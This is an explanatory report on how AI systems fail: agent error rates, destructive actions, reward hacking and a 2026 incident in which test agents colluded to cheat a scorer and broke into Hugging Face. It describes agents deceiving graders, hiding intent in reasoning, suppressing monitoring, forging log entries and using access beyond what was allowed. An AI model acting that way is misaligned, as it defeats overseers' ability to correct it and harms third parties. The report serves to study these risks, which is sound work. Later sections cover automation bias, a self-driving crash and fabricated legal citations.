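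The insurer could add an agent that checks the decision before the letter goes out. If this agent reads only the summary, it will approve the decision, because the two agree. If it reads the doctor's letter, it can notice the missing "if", but it may also repeat the first agent's mistake. Suppose the first agent misreads 2% of letters. A checker that catches 90% of these errors lowers the rate to 0.2%. But if the checker runs on the same model, repeats half of the misreadings and catches 90% of the rest, the rate is 1.1%. A person who reads the original letter before any payment stops would be a better check, at least if there is time to read every letter.

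### Why long tasks go wrong

The formula for the probability of n uses without an error, (1 − p)ⁿ, also applies to the steps of a single task. At 99% reliability per step, 100 independent steps all succeed about 37% of the time.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate falls tenfold, it can take on tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. So if a company responds to a more reliable agent by giving it longer tasks, each task may be as likely to go wrong as before.

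The formula assumes that any error ruins the task, but agents can notice and correct some of their errors. If an agent makes an error in 1% of steps and repairs half of them without further damage, its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to 61%. If it repairs 90% of them, the chance is 90%. Better error recovery can therefore help as much as making fewer errors. Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading systems in early 2026 were weak at recovering from basic errors in longer tasks.

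An agent can repair only the errors it detects, and a crash is easier to detect than a wrong total from a program that runs normally. It also cannot undo some actions. If one step in 1,000 contains an irreversible error, an agent that repairs every other error has about a 90% chance of completing 100 steps successfully.

Starting again has the same problem. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. That helps when the agent is writing a program and tests can pick out the version that works, but not when the first attempt deletes the customer records.

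Errors can also cluster in a few difficult tasks, so more than 37% of tasks may finish without an error. But an early error can cause later ones. An agent that opens the wrong customer's file at step 3 may carry out the next 97 steps correctly on the wrong account. Under the formula, this is one failed task, the same as a typing error at step 100.

### How reliable are current systems?

Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. If errors occur at a steady rate over the length of a task, the error rate fell by about two-thirds. The half-hour figure is already out of date, since the best agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Task length measures what agents can achieve, but it is a poor guide to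 how much damage they do when they fail.

Tests of destructive actions come closer to measuring that. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Anthropic's safety documentation, gives a failure rate of 0.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in 2026, compared with 25% for the older Claude Opus 4.5. An agent that fails in 0.8% of risky situations still has a 55% chance of failing at least once in 100 of them.

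The result also depends heavily on the test. In another test, the testers wrote the beginning of the model's response, which can steer it towards a bad course of action. Mythos Preview then acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 40–48%. By contrast, in Anthropic's monitoring, the model worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. These figures are compatible because testers choose situations in which something is likely to go wrong, while most everyday requests offer little opportunity for damage. To predict accidents, a company would need to know how often its own agents encounter risky situations.

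Scores for factual accuracy and medical advice need similar care. Suppose one chatbot answers 1,000 medical questions and gets 920 right. Another answers only 800 of them, gets 760 right and tells the other 200 people to ask a doctor. The first scores higher, 92% against 76%, but gives twice as many wrong answers, 80 against 40. The number of wrong answers is also a poor measure of harm, since a wrong answer about chest pain can kill someone and one about vitamins usually won't. A useful test would therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately, and count the dangerous errors.

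### Patterns among agent accidents

The Agent Incident Registry is a public catalogue of 487 events that came to light between 2022 and early September 2026. Kumar and colleagues compiled it from 17 kinds of source, including press reports, court records and security advisories. Most of the records concern attacks, or weaknesses that researchers found before anyone exploited them. In 92 records nobody attacked the system, and 87 of these involve real harm. That harm can be as minor as lost data, so only some of these cases would count as serious hardship.

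In the typical accidents in this group, an agent runs a destructive computer command or publishes something nobody asked it to publish, or a machine loses control of its movements. The registry's figures imply that 44 of the 92 cases involve physical machines such as robots, and that in another 38 a generative system, such as a language model, acted by itself.

Agent failures without consequences rarely make the news. The Philadelphia tip, for example, might have stayed unknown if Anthropic had not disclosed it. The share of failures that caused harm in this sample, 87 out of 92, therefore can't be applied to agent failures in general. Kumar and colleagues say that their counts are not failure rates. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in how people see these risks.

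Such counts from the registry can easily mislead. Among generative systems that acted, 54% of the records about fully autonomous agents involve real harm, compared with 8% of those about agents that needed a person's approval for important actions. But 23 of the 25 records in the approval group come from research demonstrations and reports of weaknesses, which rarely harm anyone. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole catalogue for the type of record, the shares were 45% and 41%. Approval may well prevent accidents, but these records don't establish whether it does. For 390 of the 487 events, the sources also don't record whether any safeguard worked.

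The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker's instruction is hidden in information an agent receives from a tool. An agent could pass all of them and still delete a database with no attacker involved. To cover such accidents, the researchers suggest varying the workload, the agent's permissions, the state of the system and the chances of recovery. In a test based on the Replit case, testers would declare a code freeze, leave the agent with access to a copy of the database, and record whether it deletes anything.

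## Systems that pursue the wrong aim

An AI system can also cause harm while working well if it has learned to pursue something its developers did not want. This often starts when training rewards a measure of success that the system can satisfy without doing the job. Researchers call this reward hacking, which *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) defines as earning a passing score by exploiting flaws in how the work is graded.

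### From a measure to an aim

A developer who wants a model to write good software cannot measure quality directly, so she scores a proxy, such as whether the program passes a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models will learn unintended solutions that score well unless developers design these tasks carefully.

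Suppose a model's honest attempts at a task pass the tests 20% of the time, while a program that prints the expected answers always passes. At first, the model cheats in this way in 1% of attempts. If each round of training favours the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their average score, the odds of cheating rise fivefold per round. After three rounds, the model cheats in 56% of attempts. The developer sees only that the pass rate has risen from 21% to 65%.

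A better grader reduces cheating, but it helps least on hard tasks. If it catches 90% of cheating attempts and gives them no reward, cheating earns a reward 10% of the time. Training then eliminates cheating on tasks where honest work passes 20% of the time, but still makes it more common where honest work passes only 5% of the time. On an impossible task, only cheating can earn a reward. *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, a study by Kunvar Thaman, found a similar pattern in models that had finished training. Some that almost never cheated on standard tasks did so more often on harder versions.

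OpenAI gives real examples in its technical report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. During training, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It obtained the original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no way to set one. The agent gave itself administrator rights, changed the time and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that cheating and this kind of probing both increased during training that contributed to the model behind most of the break-in.

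Such habits can outlast the tasks that produced them. In May 2026, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, asking for files they could not access. In July, agents being tested did the same. OpenAI believes the habit came from legitimate training that rewarded agents for working together through an official tool.

### Cheating with the rules in view

The right fact would have corrected the chatbot that gave a tenant the wrong deadline, but supplying facts does less for an agent that already has them. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The cheating rate was 33.0% with no rule against cheating, and 8.5% with a list of forbidden behaviour and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. Unclear rules may therefore have caused much of the original cheating, but they did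 not cause the rest. Four models cheated more when given the anti-cheating instructions.

Agents also write out their reasoning as they work. In 72% of the cheating episodes in Thaman's study, the agent gave an explicit rationale, often treating the cheat as ordinary problem-solving. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, notes that agents sometimes break an instruction while referring to it in their reasoning. Such cases are hard to explain as ignorance of the instruction.

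A model's written reasoning is imperfect evidence because it can leave out what caused an action. Developers can also make it less reliable. Vaid describes an earlier experiment in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor found cheating in its reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the model kept cheating and wrote reasoning that hid the intent. Questioning models afterwards is not much more reliable. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found that models often failed to admit cheating when asked.

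### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent was supposed to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

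Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified weakness could not be used to break in. No model had solved 198 of them, according to OpenAI, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed among themselves.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). They work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

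1. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up an unauthorised message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it over the next five days and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.
2. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything.
3. They did not rely on it, because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. Hundreds of them began looking for ways to deceive the scorer.
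4. Some hoped that Hugging Face held records of other test runs, which might show how the scorer worked. On 11 July, about 700 agents joined an attack on the company.
5. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems and, according to OpenAI, downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July.

OpenAI had never switched on the check that the agents expected, so the stolen flags would probably have passed. The agents had a wrong aim, but they were also mistaken about the check, and without that mistake the attack might not have happened.

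The two investigations differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and that many were already confident their tasks had no solution. Greenblatt (2026), summarising that investigation, reports that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to help their "peers" and the common effort to cheat, even though they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. The outside account seems better supported on motive, since the investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. But they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the attackers, and they warn that it tended to adopt the attackers' point of view.

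People made mistakes too. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, during an earlier run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. In early July, OpenAI found that agents had taken over the software store. It fixed the weaknesses it knew of and resumed testing on 7 July, but did not notice the new activity until 19 July.

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without necessary safeguards and is therefore a "public nuisance" under state law (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has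 strengthened its safeguards since July. The filing does not establish that OpenAI broke the law.

### How often agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to compare how often 20 models cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The tests cover 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, the tester asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

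The score is the share of runs that involved cheating, averaged over the scenarios. Some of the figures below come from InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
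| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The gap is wide enough that a company's choice of model matters a great deal, but the average can still mislead a buyer. A score of 8% could mean that a model cheats in 8% of runs in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. If the buyer's own work resembles one of those two, 8% greatly underestimates how often the model would cheat in that work.

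These figures also describe agents one at a time. Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to find out what happens when they can see one another's work. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, so an honest agent had to fail it or report the fault.

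When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which code had passed. Of the agents who saw a record containing an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. At the solo rate, about one agent in a team of 16 would cheat. If that cheat passed and the other 15 agents saw it, about 14 of them would also cheat at the 94% rate.

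Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, compared with 82% if it was labeled "accepted".

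Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, against 2% of the rest. But when the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation, against 32% of those who had not. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. This suggests that companies could contain much of the spread of cheating by starting new tasks with new agents and a clean record.

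Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and all the tasks involved programming. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw a cheat accepted. But it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a model that never cheats in one set of experiments may still cheat in another.

### From tests to real use

As with destructive actions, how often agents cheat in real use depends on how often they get the chance. Suppose a company gives its agents ten million tasks a year and 1% of them offer a tempting shortcut. The agents would cheat 800 times a year if they took 0.8% of those shortcuts, and 62,800 times if they took 62.8%. Few of these cheats might harm anyone, but the deleted file shows that some could.

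Nobody has a good figure for that 1%, and even the rates measured in tests depend on how people count. Estimates of cheating on Cybench, a popular cybersecurity test, range from 0.3% of all logs in a NIST audit to 37.1% of successful runs in Kouremetis's audit. The studies also used different models. NIST cautions that its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

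Anthropic suggests asking two questions before applying a test result to real use: could a similar situation plausibly arise there, and would the model behave the same way outside the test? A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse if it treats the situation as a game in which no one can be hurt.

A model's behaviour also depends on the setup it runs in. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. OpenAI was testing its own product, but such a large drop makes it unreasonable to assume that the July behaviour would carry over directly to ChatGPT. The result is less reassuring about the internal research systems, where the attack took place.

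AI systems pursue wrong aims in ordinary use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 complaints about misbehaving agents from public posts. Software classed 217 of the complaints as reward hacking. It rated 121 of all the complaints as severe, meaning the harm was irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't show how often agents misbehave because the total number of tasks is unknown.

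### Could people lose control?

Loss of control means that AI operates beyond anyone's ability to correct it. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts consider this implausible and others likely; a later section covers the probabilities they give. Loss of control would require a system with an aim that human correction would obstruct, the ability to pursue that aim against resistance, and access to enough computers or other resources. People would also have to miss what was happening, or be unable or unwilling to stop it.

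People who think this kind of mistake is likely argue that almost any lasting aim gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the aim once it is off. Sceptics doubt that AI systems have lasting aims. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. Their activity fell sharply once many of their runs ended. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group, so they were not simply pursuing their own scores.

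The evidence on ability is also mixed. Wijk and colleagues think the agents achieved things together that even a long-running agent could not have done alone. Yet in the period they studied, the agents never found a general way past the scorer, and spent days trying to satisfy a check that did not exist. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes cases in which agents came close to what they would need to set up a small operation of their own without permission. METR judges that keeping such an operation running despite a determined effort to shut it down is well beyond the abilities observed so far. This is the strongest evidence against loss of control in the near term, but it covers only the models METR observed, and abilities are improving quickly.

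Companies partly control which systems an agent can reach, and sceptics expect them to grant more access only as agents prove reliable. The July agents gained internet access that OpenAI had tried to deny them, which weakens that argument. Competition also gives companies a reason to grant access before agents prove reliable, since an agent with more access can do more work.

The main question is whether people would notice and respond in time. None of the agents in METR's list effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs. But Boone reports that, according to California's complaint, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. At least 96 of the transcripts from July also contained false entries that agents had made on purpose, though all those Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious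 tests.

OpenAI took 11 days to notice the activity that began on 8 July. It reported shutting down all work with the research model's family by 23 July, but then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Sceptics can point out that the shutdown succeeded and no agent prevented it. Those who fear loss of control can answer that OpenAI lost track of a version even though these agents were conspicuous and were not trying to survive.

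## People who trust a system too much or in the wrong place

A security tool raised an alert before the break-in at Hugging Face, and the staff on call saw no need to stop the run. Many safeguards against AI errors depend on people like them to notice a problem and step in. But they often watch a system that is right nearly all the time, which makes its errors harder to catch.

### How reliance goes wrong

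Suppose an AI system prepares drug orders in a hospital, and one order in 200 contains a dangerous error. A pharmacist who takes five minutes to check each order works almost 17 hours for every error she could find. If a new version makes half as many errors, she works 33 hours. Most days she finds nothing while the orders pile up, so she begins to skim. After a year of skimming, she is also slower to recognise a wrong dose, and she approves the next order that contains one.

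A better system can therefore do more harm. If the pharmacist caught 90% of the old version's errors, one order in 2,000 still contained an error when it reached the patient. If she catches only 70% of the new version's errors, the figure is about one in 1,300. But patients would be no worse off with a version that made a tenth as many errors as the old one, even if she stopped checking.

People who skim AI output are often responding sensibly to their jobs. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) notes that double-checking can use up the time AI saves. It also cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that the workers skipped checks mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

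The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate a job because they think people do it badly, and then leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people cannot keep a close watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly ever changes. They also lose skills they don't practise, and they are likely to have to take over in an unusual situation that demands more skill than the routine work did. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

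Trusting a machine too little is also an error. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance "misuse", even when nobody meant harm. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, as when a nurse silences a monitor after too many false alarms and misses a real one. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for the people who have to work with the result. Correcting one of these errors can cause another. If the hospital warns its pharmacist that the system is often wrong, she may check more carefully, or she may start overriding orders that were right.

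### Doctors who received wrong advice

Experiments can measure automation bias by giving people advice the researchers know is wrong. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and showed them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

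That study used no real AI model, and the researchers chose the 30% error rate for the last 40 suggestions, so the result is evidence about people, not about any product.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three flawed cases, these doctors scored about 28 points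 lower on those cases.

Part of that gap may exist because good advice helped the other group, since every doctor in the trial had AI advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports on a simulation that did include a comparison without AI. Wrong advice made the 223 health professionals less accurate than they were without AI, while correct advice helped them greatly. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and that giving them the AI's reasons does not reliably help.

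*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a later trial with 72 doctors and ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's score on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the warnings, although the true gain could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. So some doctors were evidently still accepting errors that a warning could help them catch. But every doctor in the trial received flawed advice, so it can't show whether people resist a newer model's errors any better than an older one's.

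A newer model presumably gives wrong advice less often, but neither trial could measure this because the researchers decided how many errors to plant. The traffic light may also have worked better than it would in a hospital, because the researchers put the errors into one model's advice and the other three models were unlikely to share them. Without planted errors, different models can still make the same mistake.

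### Good advice that people reject

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured both how much people lose by trusting an AI system when it is wrong and how much they lose by ignoring it when it is right. A trial that plants errors cannot show the second loss. In their study, 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could change their minds. The system, CORA, searches medical texts and ran on Meta's Llama-4 Scout model.

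The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Their decisions depended heavily on whether they thought a cited source supported CORA's answer.

| | A source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor took the advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

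Showing sources is a common safeguard against hallucination, and here it helped doctors accept good advice. It also seems to have made them less wary of bad advice, although 23 decisions are too few for a precise estimate. Still, the doctors more often failed to take good advice than gave in to bad advice. In 61 decisions they stayed wrong after CORA gave the right answer, while in 17 they gave up a right answer when CORA was wrong. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking about each question twice.

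In an earlier trial, published in 2024, doctors left even more of the AI's advice unused. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that 50 doctors worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) identifies the model as GPT-4 and also reports a 2026 trial in which AI improved doctors' diagnoses, whether they consulted it first or as a second opinion. Even then, doctor and AI together did not automatically do better than the AI alone. AI help has apparently become more useful to doctors since the GPT-4 trial, but they still don't always know when to take its advice.

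Members of the public can fail to benefit from a model that performs well on its own. In a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford asked 1,298 people in Britain to read medical scenarios and decide what might be wrong and how urgently to seek care. Working alone, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, no better on either measure than people who relied on their usual methods, such as a web search.

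Participants often left out symptoms the model needed, and they didn't always recognise the right suggestion among several. These are failures of communication more than of trust, but they can have the same result, such as a person with a dangerous headache staying at home. All three models date from 2024, and a newer one may ask better questions, though its score on a medical exam wouldn't show whether it does.

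### Does skill fade?

The pharmacist in the example became worse at her job because she practised less. The best-known evidence that this happens with AI comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years of experience. The study looked only at colonoscopies done without AI, 795 in the three months before the introduction and 648 in the three months after (Zhou, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, 2025). The share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

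Lost skill may not explain all of this large fall. The patients seen before and after the change were different, and although the researchers adjusted for age, sex and other factors, they could not rule out differences they hadn't measured. They also did not report how long doctors spent looking, which affects how much they find. Detection of the more dangerous, advanced adenomas did not drop, and doctors found eight cancers after the change compared with six before.

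A more recent study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no clear loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7% of examinations before they had AI and 30.0% after it was taken away. When the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, but not between their patients, the odds of finding one were 5% lower afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Polish study estimated a 31% fall in the odds, which is outside the range that the Norwegian data support.

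The studies used different AI products and counted different growths. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors still had AI for some of their patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had lost it. Perhaps the Polish doctors had become less watchful rather than less skilled, but neither study tested that. It is still unclear whether a few months of AI use makes doctors worse at spotting growths, and nobody knows what ten years would do, especially to doctors who train with AI from the start.

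Any loss also has to be weighed against what AI adds. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. If having AI raises the detection rate by 8 points when it is on and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, doctors find more adenomas overall as long as they use it in at least 43% of examinations. The danger is greatest for a hospital that uses AI only some of the time, or whose system fails.

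### The backup driver in Arizona

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings in 2019.

The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was more than 300 feet away. The software kept reclassifying her, but never as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally predicted a collision, it waited one second before reacting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless emergency stops. Uber had also disabled the car maker's automatic braking while Uber's software was driving. Stopping the car was then up to Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone and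 looked up about a second before the impact. At 40 miles per hour, she had about 60 feet left, and an alert driver needs about 120 feet to stop from that speed.

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also found that Uber had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention when a system seems to work well. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one and rarely reviewed footage of its drivers. In 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

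The longer a car's software drives well, the less reason a backup driver has to watch the road. Suppose the software misses a serious hazard once in 10,000 miles, and an ordinary driver misses one hazard in 100. If these failures were independent, the car would crash once in a million miles. But if the backup driver pays less attention and misses half the hazards, it would crash once in 20,000 miles. A company that tests drivers on ordinary roads and multiplies the two error rates will therefore greatly overestimate how safe its cars are.

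*Unsafe at any AUC* criticises AI developers for leaving operators and users to control risk, which shifts responsibility away from the design. Uber's arrangement fits that criticism, since it gave the last chance to prevent a crash to the person least able to use it. Human backups can still be useful, and they work better if the machine warns them early, if something checks that they are paying attention, and if the machine can make itself safe while they work out what is happening.

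### Invented citations in court

Courts provide the best running count of misplaced reliance on AI, because judges and opposing lawyers look up the cases a document cites. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions in cases where AI produced fake citations or other invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) put the total at 2,334 on 23 November 2026. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They often can't afford a lawyer, and they may not know how to check a citation.

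The number of cases Charlotin recorded fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had recorded 117 for the fourth quarter, a pace that would give about 200 by the end of December, though late additions could raise the total. He mainly credits better AI models and tools. The number of cases per AI-assisted document has probably fallen faster, since lawyers use AI more each year. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students working at firms over the summer used AI on the job, up from 80% a year earlier.

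Charlotin doubts that hallucinations are a major problem in court. But an invented case is the easiest legal error to find, because anyone can check whether the case exists. If a chatbot cites a real case but omits the exception that would have saved someone's home, the error may never enter his database.

Most of the recorded cases end in embarrassment or a fine, but in criminal law a false citation can affect whether someone stays in jail. *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (Johnson, 2026), from the nonprofit news outlet CalMatters, describes four felony cases in a small California county. In autumn 2025, prosecutors there used generative AI to write or proofread court documents and filed them with falsehoods. The prosecutors' office had at first acknowledged only one faulty brief, according to The Sacramento Bee's *Northern California Courts Grappling With AI-Generated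 Errors*.

One of the documents opposed the release of Kyle Kjoller. An appeals court later agreed that the county had jailed him unlawfully before trial, according to Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that helped bring his case. The detention order came before the document, but the invented citations could have helped keep him in jail if his lawyers had not looked them up.

Madison Maxwell, a former prosecutor who oversaw three of the four cases, said in a sworn statement in August 2026 that she did not know a language model could insert nonexistent cases while editing a document. She also said her supervisor urged prosecutors to use AI without giving them any policy or training, and refused to let her report the mistakes immediately. Maxwell was arguing against sanctions on herself, and she conceded that she can't tell which errors came from AI and which were her own. The district attorney's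 office has said its audit of the previous 18 months found no pattern of AI errors outside the four cases. Days after Maxwell's statement became public, the appeals court appointed a judge to consider whether to sanction the district attorney.

Defense lawyers who rely on AI can also harm their own clients. KSL's *Lawyer cites fake witnesses in murder case and blames ChatGPT* reports that a New Mexico lawyer appealing a client's murder conviction submitted a brief with witnesses and police testimony that ChatGPT had made up.

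Invented references are becoming more common in medical research, where fewer people check them. The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines* describes an audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers published since January 2023. The researchers flagged 4,046 references as fabricated, in 2,810 papers, or about one in 880. The rate has risen more than twelvefold since 2023. A doctor who follows a guideline based on one of these papers is relying on someone else to have checked its references, although a fabricated reference doesn't prove that the paper's findings are wrong.

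### Emotional dependence on chatbots

Some people rely on a chatbot for comfort or company. They may believe something false it tells them, but the greater danger is that they turn to it instead of to someone who could help them. These conversations are private and can continue for months, so there may be no one else checking what the chatbot says.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. According to their complaint, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages without ending the conversations. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and said in its reply to the lawsuit that ChatGPT directed him to seek help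 more than 100 times and that he got around its safeguards.

Each document presents one side's case, and neither is a court's finding. OpenAI has acknowledged in general that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That makes some of the family's account more plausible, but it doesn't show what happened in these conversations or whether they caused his death.

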